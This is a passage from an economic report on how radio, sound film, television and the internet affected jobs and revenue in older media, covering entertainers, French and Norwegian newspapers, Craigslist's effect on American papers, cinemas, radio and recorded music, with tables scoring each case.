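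How much sound film affected what happened to the musicians next is much less certain. A musician who lost a theatre job in October 1930 was looking for another in one of the worst labour markets of the century, when hotels and dance halls were also short of customers and vaudeville was closing. In better years more of the 101 might have found full-time work, in music or outside it, but nobody followed a similar group who lost their jobs in 1928, before the Depression.

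## Television, newspapers and entertainers

Television is a better test than radio or sound film of how a new medium affects jobs, because it reached American cities in different years, in an order that had little to do with how their theatres and newspapers were doing.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed American broadcasters, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population, and it approved stations in that order. In 1948 it found an error in the model it used to predict how far signals travelled. Neighbouring stations were interfering with each other, so the commission stopped issuing licences and ordered a review. The review took extensive field work, and cities next in line had to wait four years for licensing to resume.

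Early television stations made most of their own programmes. They broadcast live from studios near the antenna, because programmes relayed from elsewhere arrived with a poor picture. A new station therefore gave a few local performers an audience far larger than any theatre in town could hold. After videotape arrived in 1956, production moved to a few national centres.

### Why a larger audience can mean fewer performers

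In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how technology that lets performers reach larger audiences can make a few of them very rich while others lose work. Economists call this the superstar model. If the best comedian can reach a whole city at once, people no longer have to settle for the tenth best.

In the version that Koenig uses, each theatre hires one performer, and the best performers work in the biggest theatres. A theatre of size s with a performer of talent t earns

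revenue = π(s × t)^(1/φ)

where π is the price of a unit of entertainment and φ measures how much harder it is to serve a large audience than a small one. Television lowers φ.

Suppose s × t is 100 for a star and 4 for an ordinary performer. If φ is 2 and π is 1, the star brings in 10 and the ordinary performer 2. If φ falls to 1.5 and the price stays the same, the figures rise to 21.5 and 2.5. But the fall in φ also puts much more entertainment on sale, which lowers its price. If the price falls by 30 per cent, the star brings in 15.1, about 50 per cent more than when φ was 2, and the ordinary performer 1.8, which is 12 per cent less. Pay follows revenue, so some ordinary performers will earn less than they could in another occupation and will leave.

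The model predicts that pay rises most at the very top, middle-paying jobs become scarcer and total employment falls. The prediction about middle-paying jobs holds only if demand for entertainment is fairly inelastic. If people wanted much more entertainment as it became cheaper, its price would fall less and ordinary performers could keep their audiences.

The model also requires that quantity cannot replace quality, as Koenig explained to the American Economic Association in *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023). If two mediocre workers can achieve as much as one very good one, the very good worker earns at most twice as much as either of them. That limit does not apply to comedians, because two mediocre ones are a poor replacement for a good one.

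### What happened to entertainers

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each a town or city with its commuter belt. He used the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 to count actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers.

The effect of a local station depended on how much an entertainer earned relative to all American workers.

| Position among all American earners | Effect of a station on the number of local entertainers at that level |
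|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up about 50%, but the data are also consistent with no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Small rise |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fall |
| Bottom quarter | Rise |

Before television, about 4 in every 100 entertainers earned enough to be in the top 1 per cent of Americans, which required an income of $8,050 in 1950. Each television station added about four more per 100. Poorer performers leaving the occupation can't explain this increase, because Koenig divided by a fixed number of entertainers, not the number still working.

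Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent in areas that could receive a television signal, with a margin of error from about 1 per cent to a little over 20 per cent. When Koenig allowed for differences in the age, sex and race of the local population, the estimated loss was about 11 per cent and the margin just included zero. Television therefore probably reduced the number of entertainers, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

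The census counts television and dance-hall musicians in the same occupation, so the 13 per cent fall is a net loss, after counting the performing jobs that television created. Combining the two results shows roughly how entertainers without top incomes fared. Of every 100 entertainers before television, 4 had top incomes and 96 did not. Afterwards there were 87, of whom 8 had top incomes and 79 did not, so the number without top incomes fell by 18 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the two results cover slightly different areas.

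From 1940 to 1970, the number of entertainers also grew more slowly than the number of workers in bars, restaurants and other leisure businesses, although Americans were spending more on leisure. That comparison alone cannot show that television was responsible, since many other things changed in those thirty years.

The licence freeze gives better evidence, because the cities whose planned stations it blocked served as a placebo test. Koenig found no rise in top pay in those cities before, during or after the years when their stations should have opened. He also found no loss of employment there, though that estimate is less precise.

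The local effect on top pay had disappeared by 1970, after videotape replaced local filming. Television's effect on entertainers had become national by then, so this does not mean that the lost jobs came back. Some cities gained from the move to national production, so Koenig controlled for each place's natural advantages for filming, such as sunshine and scenery. He measured these by the place's share of American films in 1920, before television.

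Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, was a star of the Los Angeles station KTLA. Readers of the local TV Guide voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition, but he never achieved it. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching the piano and playing at events such as shopping-mall openings. Television had raised him above other local performers, and videotape then exposed him to competition from performers across the country.

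Koenig found little migration between cities, and it could account for at most a quarter of the effect. Television also doesn't seem to have rewarded a new kind of talent, since early stations mostly hired people who were already successful on stage. A trade magazine predicted in 1948 that "television is going to be made by stars."

The doubling of top earners depends on the 1950 census, the only one taken between the spread of commercial stations and the arrival of videotape, and Koenig's tests do not remove this limitation. Fewer than one American home in ten had a television then. The finding describes the first few years of a new medium, and the effect might have been larger if local production had lasted until most homes had a set.

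The employment estimate also uses later censuses, but it comes from the older type of regression, so forbidden comparisons could make it too small if the losses grew over time.

Different versions of Koenig's paper emphasise different figures. The June 2020 version reported that a television station multiplied the audiences of top entertainers nearly fourfold and raised the share of income going to the top percentile by 50 per cent. By February 2021 Koenig put the increase in audiences at nearly threefold. The December 2021 version gives no such multiple in its main results. It reports the doubling of top earners and the 13 per cent fall in employment, and the American Economic Association gives the same two figures for the article published in 2023. The revised audience figure changes the estimate of how much entertainers' reach grew, but not the estimated effects on top earners and employment.

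### American newspapers

Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2024), in *Media Competition and News Diets*, used the same staggered rollout to study how television affected American newspapers, with data on the papers' finances and content from 1944 to 1964. They found that television reduced newspapers' readership and advertising. Newspapers responded by publishing less, and they cut local news in particular.

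Total daily newspaper circulation was still rising in these years, but so was the population. Newspapers in a town with television could sell more copies than before and still sell fewer than they would have without it.

American newspapers cut local news even though television did not provide it. Their readers paid for local stories together with national news, which the papers bought cheaply from agencies. Television made the papers' national news less attractive, so they lost readers and had less money for local stories, which cost more because their own reporters had to write them. Free national news on television might have been expected to make local reporting more valuable, and Laforet credits a strategy of focusing on local news with saving newspapers.

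Angelucci and colleagues link the loss of local news to a change in voting. After television arrived, each party's share of the congressional vote moved closer to its share of the presidential vote, plausibly because voters who knew less about their local candidates voted by party. This fits the earlier finding that newspapers lost much of their influence on presidential turnout once broadcasters covered the campaign.

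The study's main findings are about readers, advertising and content, not employment. Less local news suggests less work for local reporters, but newspapers could have kept the same reporters and had them write shorter articles or cover other subjects. Evidence on what happens to journalists when a newspaper loses advertising to television comes from France.

### French newspapers and television advertising

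French television was a state monopoly, and the law banned it from advertising brands until 1968, when many households already owned a set. In October 1967 the government announced that it would lift the ban to pay for colour broadcasts and new programmes, and the first commercial appeared a year later. *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2019) uses this change to separate the effect of losing advertisers from the effect of losing readers.

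When television first arrives in a town, newspapers lose readers and advertisers at the same time. In France in 1968, television added advertising but kept almost the same programmes. It carried two minutes of advertising a day in 1968, four in 1969 and eight in 1970. Television ownership kept growing at its previous rate, and the broadcaster did not start showing more news. Readers therefore had no new reason to give up their newspaper, but companies that wanted to advertise a brand nationally could now do so on television.

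National newspapers depended on advertising from companies that could also use national television. Local newspapers relied more on classified advertisements and on local shops, which had little use for national television. Angelucci and Cagé therefore treated the national papers as the affected group and the local ones as the comparison. They collected records for 12 national and 68 local French papers from 1960 to 1974. They counted journalists using the files of the commission that issues French press cards, because newspapers could not legally employ a professional journalist for more than three months without a card.

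An earlier version of the paper, Angelucci and Cagé (2017), gives the following changes in national newspapers relative to local ones.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | −24% |
| Price of advertising | −14% to −40%, depending on how it is measured |
| Number of journalists | −21% |
| Space given to news | No change |
| Subscription price | −11% |
| Price at the newsstand | No change |
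| Copies sold per day | No change |

National papers kept selling as many copies as before and gave as much space to news, but employed about a fifth fewer journalists, so employment did not simply follow sales.

Advertising brought in 47 per cent of the average newspaper's revenue, so a 24 per cent fall in advertising revenue would have cut total revenue by about 11 per cent. On that estimate, the number of journalists fell by nearly twice that percentage. Papers that relied more heavily on advertising would have lost more, perhaps up to a fifth of their revenue.

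Angelucci and Cagé explain this with a model of a newspaper that sells its content to readers and its readers' attention to advertisers. Hiring reporters attracts readers, and each extra reader brings in advertising revenue as well as the cover price. When advertisers pay less per reader, the paper gains less from hiring reporters, so it cuts its newsroom. The readers who care most about original reporting are the least sensitive to price. As they lose interest, the paper has to charge less to keep the rest, which would explain the cheaper subscriptions. Survey data for some of the papers suggest that their readers became less wealthy and less educated.

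A loss of readers may not show up in the number of copies sold. Cheaper subscriptions raised the share of subscribers by 23 per cent, and a subscriber's copy counts as sold whether or not anyone reads it.

This study is the most informative of the television cases for jobs, because it counts journalists, has a comparison group and isolates a single cause. Its main weakness is the small number of national papers, most of them based in Paris. The strikes and protests of May 1968, which took place between the announcement and the first commercial, could have affected these papers differently from papers elsewhere. The estimates also changed between versions. In a 2016 VoxEU column on an earlier version, the two economists put the fall in advertising revenue at 17 per cent and the fall in journalists at 11 per cent. Newsrooms shrank in all versions, but the first estimate of the fall in journalists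 was about half the later one.

In the 1960s, publishers' federations predicted that television would take 40 to 50 per cent of the press's advertising revenue. National papers lost about half that, and the government had deliberately limited the loss by allowing few commercials.

### Cinemas

Cinemas lost a much larger share of their audience than newspapers did, but it is harder to say how much of the loss television caused. By the usual industry estimates, weekly attendance at American cinemas fell from about 90 million in 1946 to 60 million in 1950 and 40 million in 1960. Annual takings fell from about $1.7 billion to less than $1 billion over the same period, even before adjusting for inflation.

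About 9 per cent of homes had a television in 1950, when cinema attendance had already fallen by a third. If those households had gone to the cinema as often as others and then stopped completely, attendance would have dropped by about 8 million a week, but it dropped by 30 million. Television arrived first in large cities, where people went to the cinema most, so it may have reduced attendance somewhat more than this estimate suggests. Even so, most of the fall before 1950 must have had other causes.

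One possible cause was the growth of the suburbs. After the war, millions of young couples bought houses far from the city-centre cinemas, had children and spent their money on cars and furniture. Another was the Supreme Court's 1948 ruling in an antitrust case against Paramount and the other large studios. It stopped the studios from forcing cinemas to buy films in bundles, and led them to sell their cinema chains. Without guaranteed buyers, they made fewer films and kept fewer actors and writers on long contracts.

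British cinemas help to separate these explanations because the ruling did not apply to them. Annual admissions fell from about 1.6 billion in 1946 to 1.2 billion in 1955 and 0.5 billion in 1960. The steepest fall came after commercial television began in 1955, as television spread quickly. A collapse of this size could therefore happen without the ruling. Himmelweit's surveys of English children found that television took time from the cinema.

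Television was probably the main cause of the fall in cinema attendance in the 1950s, but not of the fall in the late 1940s. These figures are national totals, so they cannot show how many cinema staff lost their jobs because of television. But by the end of the 1950s the film studios were making many of the series that Americans watched at home, so some of the people who had worked on films could keep working in the same buildings on television.

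### Radio after television

Radio is the best example of Riepl's law in its original sense, because it survived by changing its use. In the 1940s Americans spent their evenings listening to drama, comedy and variety shows on the national networks. Television offered the same kinds of shows with pictures, and the networks moved their most popular performers and sponsors to it. Radio stations turned to recorded music, local news and local advertising, and people listened in the car or while doing something else. The last of the long-running network radio dramas ended in 1962.

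Estimates from the advertising trade show how the revenue moved.

| Radio advertising in the United States ($ millions) | 1950 | 1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National networks | 196 | 43 | −78% |
| National advertisers buying time on individual stations | 136 | 222 | +63% |
| Local advertisers | 273 | 428 | +57% |
| Total | 605 | 692 | +14% |

Prices rose by a little under a quarter in those ten years, so total revenue fell by about 7 per cent in real terms. This is inconclusive under the 10 per cent rule, although the networks lost more than three-quarters of their radio income. The revenue that replaced it also had to support more stations, as the number of AM stations in the United States grew from about 2,100 in 1949 to about 3,500 in 1960.

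This change had other causes besides television. The number of radio stations more than doubled in the few years after the war, before most people had seen a television, and the new stations needed cheap programmes and local customers. Car radios and, from 1954, portable transistor sets also gave people new places to listen. These developments may explain why local radio grew, but not why the networks lost their evening audiences and sponsors.

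Network and local radio offered different jobs to the people who made programmes. A network drama needed writers, actors, sound-effects staff and often an orchestra, while a local station could fill the same hour with one disc jockey and some records. More stations meant more announcers, engineers and advertising salespeople, so total employment in radio may well have risen, but that would not have helped an actor in a radio serial who did not get work in television.

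### Scoring the cases

The table uses the five outcomes and the 10 per cent threshold. The changes for cinema and radio are national totals, and television caused only part of them.

| Case | Audience for the old medium | Revenue of its firms | Jobs in the old medium | Jobs in the new medium | Incumbent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American entertainers | Not measured | Not measured | Displacement: about −13%, counting television work | Included in the same figure | Future television stars were mostly already well paid; others unknown |
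| American newspapers | Loss where television arrived, though total circulation rose | Loss of advertising where television arrived | Unknown | Up from nothing | Unknown |
| French national newspapers | Inconclusive: copies sold unchanged | Substitution: advertising −24% | Displacement: journalists −21% | No sign of a rise in news | Unknown |
| American cinemas, 1946 to 1960 | Substitution: about −55% | Substitution: down more than 40% | Unknown | Up from nothing, partly in the film studios | Unknown |
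| American radio, 1950 to 1960 | Network evening audience lost, other listening survived | Inconclusive: about −7% after inflation | Unknown in total, but most network drama work disappeared | Up from nothing | Some stars moved to television; others unknown |

The evidence that television caused the changes is strong for entertainers' top pay and French newspapers' advertising revenue, and moderate for the number of entertainers and French journalists. Employment fell in both studies that counted workers. Entertainers lost work because a few performers could reach a mass audience, and French journalists lost work because advertisers moved some of their spending to television. Recorded scores had taken over the work of cinema musicians, but no machine took over the work of these entertainers or journalists.

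## The internet and newspaper jobs

The internet could deliver everything a newspaper sold, including the news, shop ads and classified ads for jobs, flats and used cars. Television had competed for only part of that business, and forty years after it began to spread, American newspapers still provided almost half a million jobs. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information*, an annual series that counts self-employed and unpaid family workers as well as employees.

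| Year | Jobs at US newspapers | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 490,600 | – |
| 2000 | 459,000 | −0.7% |
| 2010 | 266,600 | −5.3% |
| 2020 | 120,200 | −7.7% |
| 2025 | 82,200 | −7.3% |

By 2025 newspapers had lost five of every six jobs they had in 1990, with nearly all of the losses coming after 2000. That timing fits the spread of the internet, but those years also included a deep recession, and readers had been giving up print for decades. To separate the causes, economists have studied the rollout of broadband in Norway and of the classified advertising site Craigslist in the United States.

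### Broadband in Norway

In the late 1990s the Norwegian parliament adopted a plan to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price. Public money was limited, and mountains and fjords made cabling slow, so some municipalities got broadband years before others. Bhuller and colleagues used these delays to study 81 newspapers, which together had more than 90 per cent of the market, from 2000 to 2010. Before broadband arrived, newspaper sales had not been growing or shrinking faster in the municipalities that got it early.

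Norwegian publishers sold 1.05 copies of each edition per household in 2000 and about 0.75 in 2010. Over the same period, the share of households using broadband rose from almost none to 62 per cent. The study estimates that broadband caused almost 40 per cent of the fall in print circulation.

The fall of almost 30 per cent in newspaper revenue reported in the study's summary is the estimated effect of broadband use rising from no households to all of them. The last column of the table multiplies the estimates for revenue and staff by 0.62 to give the effect at the level of use Norway had reached in 2010.

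| Outcome per household | If broadband use rose from none to all households | At the level of use in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Print copies sold | −19% | −12% |
| Revenue from readers | −33% | −21% |
| Revenue from advertisers | −23% | −14% |
| Revenue from both | −28% | −17% |
| Total costs | −28% | −17% |
| Hours worked by managers | −38% | −24% |
| Hours worked by journalists | −38% | −23% |
| Hours worked by other staff | −55% | −34% |

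Newspapers' actual revenue fell by 11 per cent over the decade. On these estimates, it would have grown slightly without broadband.

Norwegians kept reading the news. As print readership fell, online readership rose by a similar amount, and about two-thirds of the increase went to the newspapers' own websites. The study finds no significant change in total readership, but its margin of error runs from a loss of nearly half to a gain of more than a third. A national survey provides better evidence. It found that the share of people who read any news, on paper or online, rose slightly over the decade.

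The newspapers therefore kept most of their audience but lost a lot of money. They gave their articles away online, and the first Norwegian paywalls appeared only in 2011. The revenue figures in the table include online sales and advertising, so they show that an online reader brought in much less money than a print reader. Publishers now face a harder version of this problem with AI summaries of the news.

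Costs fell almost as much as revenue, and the study finds no significant change in profits. Newspapers printed fewer pages, but they saved most by employing fewer people. Wages made up 44 per cent of their costs in 2000 and 54 per cent of the savings that broadband caused. Hourly pay for journalists barely changed, so newspapers reduced their wage bills by cutting hours and jobs.

The study estimates that broadband had eliminated about 2,550 full-time newspaper jobs by 2010. The newspapers' staff fell by 1,800, from the equivalent of 8,300 full-time workers in 2000 to 6,500 in 2010, so the estimate implies that employment would have grown without broadband. The estimate may be too high because it relies on government employment registers, which imply a 51 per cent cut in salaries at full broadband use, while the newspapers' own accounts imply a 34 per cent cut in the wage bill. If hourly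 pay did not change, the lower figure would mean a loss of about 1,750 jobs, close to the actual decline.

Staff other than managers and journalists, such as receptionists, printers and delivery workers, lost the largest share of their hours. The internet affected most newspaper workers through competition, but it also affected printers and delivery workers through automation, since a website reaches readers without a press or a van. The estimate for journalists is much less certain than the one for other staff, with a margin of error from a loss of about 80 per cent to a very small gain.

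These newspapers cut costs quickly without losing profits, and Bhuller and colleagues suggest two reasons why they had not done so earlier. Norwegian law generally lets firms dismiss workers only when the firm is in economic difficulty, and strong unions made firms share profits with staff. On this account, falling revenue gave publishers both a reason and a legal basis for dismissals.

Bhuller and colleagues report in their online appendix that no newspaper in their sample closed between 2000 and 2010, apart from a few that merged. Riepl's law therefore passes its usual test in Norway. The papers survived and stayed profitable, but the industry employed about a fifth fewer people.

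### Why Norway's local papers lost less

Broadband had almost no effect on local newspaper sales in Norway, where local papers made up about two-thirds of circulation. The estimate rules out a loss of more than about 7 per cent, even if every household had broadband. With universal broadband, the two national tabloids, VG and Dagbladet, would have lost about 60 per cent of their print circulation, and the other national papers a similar share. Local papers lost readers throughout the decade, but mostly for other reasons.

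The best-supported explanation is market power. A local paper was often the only detailed source of news about its area, and few websites offered a replacement. Tabloid readers could get football results and celebrity news free from many websites, including the tabloids' own, and the tabloids' online readership almost tripled. Bhuller and colleagues found that the papers with the smallest shares of their local markets suffered most of the damage.

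Government subsidies probably mattered less. Local papers earned about 46 per cent of the industry's revenue and received almost 62 per cent of its direct subsidies, while tabloids were not eligible for any. But these subsidies averaged only about 2 per cent of newspapers' revenue, so they could not have made up for a large loss of readers.

Local papers also devoted less space to sport and entertainment and more to politics and finance, which readers could less easily find elsewhere. This may have helped them keep readers, but it could also have happened because their remaining readers were older and perhaps more interested in politics.

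The other national papers, such as the business daily Dagens Næringsliv, lost both print and online readers. Their print and online editions may have been complements, so that people who stopped buying the paper also stopped visiting its website. The same technology therefore affected three kinds of newspaper differently, and a single estimate for "newspapers" averages these effects together.

### Craigslist and classified advertising

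American newspapers depended much more on advertising than Norwegian ones, which earned about as much from sales as from advertising. In 2000 American papers earned $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Classified ads brought in 40 per cent of the advertising money.

Craig Newmark founded Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995. It began opening sites for other cities in 2000 and covered 331 places by 2008. Most of its classified ads were free, and it carried no news or display advertisements, the larger ads companies buy to promote a brand or a sale. Its arrival in a city therefore affected only one source of newspaper revenue, much as television commercials did in France in 1968.

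Djourelova and colleagues compared more than 1,500 daily newspapers before and after Craigslist reached their counties. Craigslist had gone first to large cities with good internet connections, so the researchers controlled for population and the number of internet providers. After that adjustment, its arrival date was unrelated to the size of the local papers or their staff.

They also compared papers that relied heavily on classified notices with papers that did not. Few newspapers published figures on this, so the researchers used whether a paper employed a classified advertising manager in 2000 as a proxy. Papers with such a manager had printed about 35 per cent more pages of classified notices than similar papers without one.

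The 2021 version of the study finds that the average newspaper cut 1.2 jobs after Craigslist arrived, about 6 per cent of the staff the study counts. The whole loss came from papers that relied on classified ads. Relative to other papers, their staff fell by about 14 per cent of the average newspaper's staff. The number of newspapers in a county did not change.

The study counted only the posts that each newspaper listed in an industry yearbook, about 21 per paper and mostly managers and editors. Across 1,500 papers this comes to some 32,000 posts, when the industry had 459,000 jobs. The study therefore gives good evidence about senior staff but little about reporters, printers or delivery workers. Even for senior staff, its average loss of 6 per cent could be too low, because it comes from the older kind of regression. One of the newer methods showed no decline before Craigslist arrived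 and a loss that grew for several years afterwards.

Papers reliant on classified notices cut their advertising managers most, by about 23 per cent, and cut their news executives and editors by about 9 per cent. The number of politics editors fell, but the number of sports and entertainment editors did not change significantly. The papers printed as many pages as before, so the remaining editors probably had more work.

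Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) report the same pattern in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Papers that relied on classified ads cut management and newsroom staff, including politics editors. The size of the fall in political coverage is less certain. In 2021 the researchers found that these papers mentioned their local members of Congress and candidates about 30 per cent less often. Butts (2025) gives an average fall of 12 per cent in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, an article from Stanford's business school on the published study.

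The two figures may describe different groups of newspapers. The 30 per cent applied to papers reliant on classified notices, while the 2021 estimate for all papers was between 3 and 10 per cent, too small to distinguish from no effect. The estimate may also have shrunk as the researchers revised their methods. Either way, 12 per cent is the safer figure for the average newspaper.

Papers that relied on classified notices also lost about 4 per cent of their circulation. The whole decline came from people likely to read the general news, which suggests that readers did not leave because the notices had moved to Craigslist. The researchers identified likely news and classified readers from surveys taken before most of Craigslist's expansion. The likely news readers did not read more news online or in other papers. The most likely sequence is that papers lost advertising, cut editors, covered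 less politics and then lost the readers who cared about it.

An earlier study had looked at prices. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, compared newspapers in the same way. A summary from NYU Stern gives their results for papers with classified advertising managers:

| Outcome after Craigslist arrived | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of a classified notice | −20.7% |
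| Subscription price | +3.3% |
| Circulation | −4.4% |
| Price of a display advertisement | −3.1% |

Djourelova and colleagues later found a very similar fall in circulation but no significant change in what subscribers paid. They attribute the difference on prices to their fuller data and to measuring each paper's reliance on classified notices before Craigslist arrived. The French case suggests that the price cut on classified notices is the more important result for jobs.

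Seamans and Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved buyers of classified advertising $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. When advertisers moved from newspapers to television, their money paid for programmes and the people who made them. Craigslist ran its sites with a few dozen employees, and much of the money that newspapers lost to it stayed with the people who would have paid for notices. Their spending could support jobs elsewhere, but those jobs had no particular connection with news.

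### The older decline of print

A common objection to blaming the internet is that print was already shrinking. Bhuller and colleagues report that Gentzkow pointed out in 2014 that American print circulation had been falling at almost the same rate since 1980. The decline sped up a little after the internet arrived, but the extra loss accounted for only about a 10 per cent fall in readership. In the Norwegian study, more than 60 per cent of the fall in circulation had causes other than home broadband, which partly supports this objection. Both results allow for some effect of the internet, but a much smaller one than the industry's collapse might suggest.

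The objection holds for readership but is much weaker for jobs. Circulation fell during the 1990s, but newspaper employment fell by only 6 per cent. Readers provided less than a fifth of American newspapers' revenue in 2000, so a paper could lose many of them without cutting its staff in proportion, as long as advertisers kept paying. Between 2000 and 2010 advertising revenue fell by 47 per cent, from $49 billion to $26 billion, and employment fell by 42 per cent.

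The financial crisis explains part of that fall. About half of the jobs lost in the decade disappeared between 2007 and 2010, when advertisers were cutting their budgets everywhere. But newspapers lost jobs faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, even though the American economy mostly grew. Neither a recession nor a slow decline in readership that began in 1980 can explain the faster losses.

Craigslist also explains only a small part of the loss. The $5 billion that advertisers saved comes to about $0.6 billion a year, while newspapers earned almost $20 billion from classified notices in 2000. Newspapers lost notices to specialised sites for jobs, cars and houses, and display advertising to Google and Facebook. Those companies served the whole country, so comparing counties with and without Craigslist misses most of their effect. The internet was probably the main cause of the job losses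 after 2000, but the rollout studies measure only two parts of its effect, and no study combines all the parts into one reliable estimate.

### Jobs in online publishing

Some of the lost jobs reappeared online. American newspaper jobs fell from nearly 458,000 in June 1990 to about 183,000 in March 2016, while jobs in internet publishing and broadcasting grew from about 30,000 to nearly 198,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These monthly figures leave out the self-employed, so the newspaper total for 1990 is lower than in the annual series. Nieman Lab's *There are now more Americans working for online only outlets than newspapers* (2016) reports that internet publishing overtook newspapers in number of jobs in October 2015. The Conversation's *The story of the nosebleed decline of the newspaper industry* took the same figures as a sign that internet publishing had made up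 for at least part of the loss.

Newspapers lost 275,000 jobs over those 26 years and online publishing gained 168,000, or about 61 for every 100 lost. That ratio overstates how many of the lost jobs were replaced. Nieman Lab warned that the online category included many jobs that had little in common with newspaper work. The category already contained 30,000 jobs in June 1990, before the public could use the web, so it must have included other kinds of work from the start. A related Bureau of Labor Statistics series that also counts web search portals, such as Google, rose from 67,000 jobs in January 2007 to 206,000 in September 2016.

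Neither online series has a direct continuation, because American statisticians have since redrawn their industry categories. The closest current category combines search portals with libraries, archives and other information services. It had about 182,800 jobs in August 2026, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but it is too broad to measure employment in online news.

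The monthly figures for publishing have a similar problem, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software companies as publishers. Its *All Employees, Publishing Industries* shows 880,000 jobs in October 2026, down from 893,400 in June. Newspapers had only 82,200 jobs in 2025, less than a tenth of the total, and the fall since June could have happened entirely in software. The latest figure for newspapers alone is the annual one for 2025, which shows a loss of 8.5 per cent in a year.

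Even if the internet had created as many jobs as newspapers lost, those jobs might have done little for former newspaper workers. A daily paper needed reporters, advertising staff and delivery workers in or near the town it served. A website could serve that town from anywhere, as Craigslist did from San Francisco, and many of the larger online publishers were in New York or California. A press operator in Ohio would have had to move to take one of these jobs, and would usually have needed different skills.

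Skill probably mattered at least as much as distance. In Norway, printers, delivery workers and office staff lost more of their hours than journalists did. News websites need few printers or delivery drivers, while reporters and editors could move to an online publisher more easily. But the American papers most exposed to Craigslist cut politics editors, and their readers did not switch to online news, so there is no sign that local political websites grew fast enough to hire those editors.

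There is less evidence on pay. The Norwegian study shows that journalists who kept their jobs earned about the same per hour as before, but it does not give the pay of those who left. The American totals count a part-time post as one job and do not include wages. It is therefore unknown whether the new online jobs paid as well as the old ones.

What happened to individual workers is equally uncertain. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED Blog says that the figures for print and digital publishing do not point to a large-scale switch of workers between the two, but this is a cautious reading of totals, which do not track individual careers. Bhuller and colleagues say that their estimate of 2,550 lost jobs does not account for people who found work in other industries. Norway's registers link workers to their employers, so researchers could in principle follow them from one job to the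 next. This study used the records only to measure each newspaper's staff.

Newspapers therefore count as displacement in both countries under the report's 10 per cent rule. Online publishing counts as a gain in jobs, though it is uncertain how much of that gain was in news. The result for incumbent workers is unknown, as it was for radio and television.

### Recorded music

Record companies faced competition from the internet slightly earlier than newspapers did. Napster, a program released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. By the American record industry's own count, its revenue fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than $7 billion in the mid-2010s.

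As with radio, people argued over whether file-sharing replaced music purchases or prompted them. Bhuller and colleagues cite five studies of the question. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) compared downloads of individual albums with their sales in 2002 and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Liebowitz, who had also questioned whether radio helped record sales, disputed their methods.

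Most of the other evidence suggests that downloads did replace some purchases. Rob and Waldfogel (2006) surveyed American college students and estimated that every five albums they downloaded reduced sales by about one album. Adermon and Liang (2014) studied a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier to identify people who shared files. Music sales rose sharply compared with neighbouring countries, then fell back within about six months, probably because few people were prosecuted. This is some of the best evidence in the dispute, since tastes are unlikely to have changed suddenly at the same time as the law, but it covers only one country over a short period.

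Streaming services such as Spotify then gave people a cheap legal alternative to file-sharing. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated that about 137 streams replaced the sale of one track, and that the payments for those streams roughly made up for the lost sale. Streaming also drew people away from piracy. American record revenue passed its 1999 level in 2021, but it was still much lower when adjusted for inflation.

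These studies measured sales and revenue but not employment, so the recovery in revenue is weak evidence that jobs recovered too. Streaming a song doesn't require a pressing plant, warehouse or shop, and the American chain Tower Records closed its stores in 2006, long before the music industry's revenue began to rise again.

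## What separates the cases where jobs grew from those where they fell

In several cases, including recorded music, researchers tracked revenue but did not count workers. The table compares the main cases from radio to the internet. Sound film changed how cinemas worked instead of competing with them, so cinema is the old medium in its three rows.

| Case | Channel | Audience for the old medium | Revenue of its firms | Jobs in the old medium | Jobs in the new medium | Incumbent workers | Evidence that the technology was the cause |
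|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live musicians, radio | Reach | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed: up in smaller places, down in large cities | 2,450 year-round jobs in 1949 | Unknown | Moderate |
| Record companies, radio | Competition | Record sales −65%, 1921–38 | Fell, then recovered after 1939 | Unknown | Up from nothing | Unknown | Moderate before 1933 |
| Cinema musicians, sound film | Automation and reach | Attendance +80%, 1926–30 | Unknown | −50% in two years | Some studio work | 15% had full-time music work a year later | Strong |
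| Projectionists, sound film | None: the machine needed them | As above | Unknown | Licensed posts +55% in Washington, people in the booths +4% | Same jobs | Pay rose | Strong in Washington, weak nationally |
| Film actors, sound film | None: the skills changed | As above | Unknown | Rose | Same jobs | Careers ended more often | Moderate |
| Local entertainers, television | Reach | Unknown | Unknown | −13%, counting television work | Included in the same figure | A few stars gained, others unknown | Strong for top pay, moderate for jobs |
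| French national newspapers, television advertising | Competition | Copies sold unchanged | Advertising −24% | Journalists −21% | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate for jobs |
| American newspapers, television | Competition | Fell where television arrived | Advertising fell where television arrived | Unknown | Up from nothing | Unknown | Moderate |
| Cinemas, television | Competition | −55%, 1946–60 | Down more than 40% | Unknown | Up, partly in the film studios | Unknown | Moderate for the 1950s |
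| Radio, television | Competition | Networks lost their evening audience, other listening survived | −7% after inflation | Unknown | Up from nothing | Some stars moved to television | Moderate for the networks |
| Norwegian newspapers, internet | Competition, plus automation of printing and delivery | Little change, counting online readers | −17% | About −22%, 2000–10 | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate for jobs |
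| American newspapers, internet | Competition, plus some automation | Print readership fell | Advertising −47%, 2000–10 | −42%, 2000–10 | Up, but many had little to do with news | Unknown | Strong for Craigslist's part, moderate overall |

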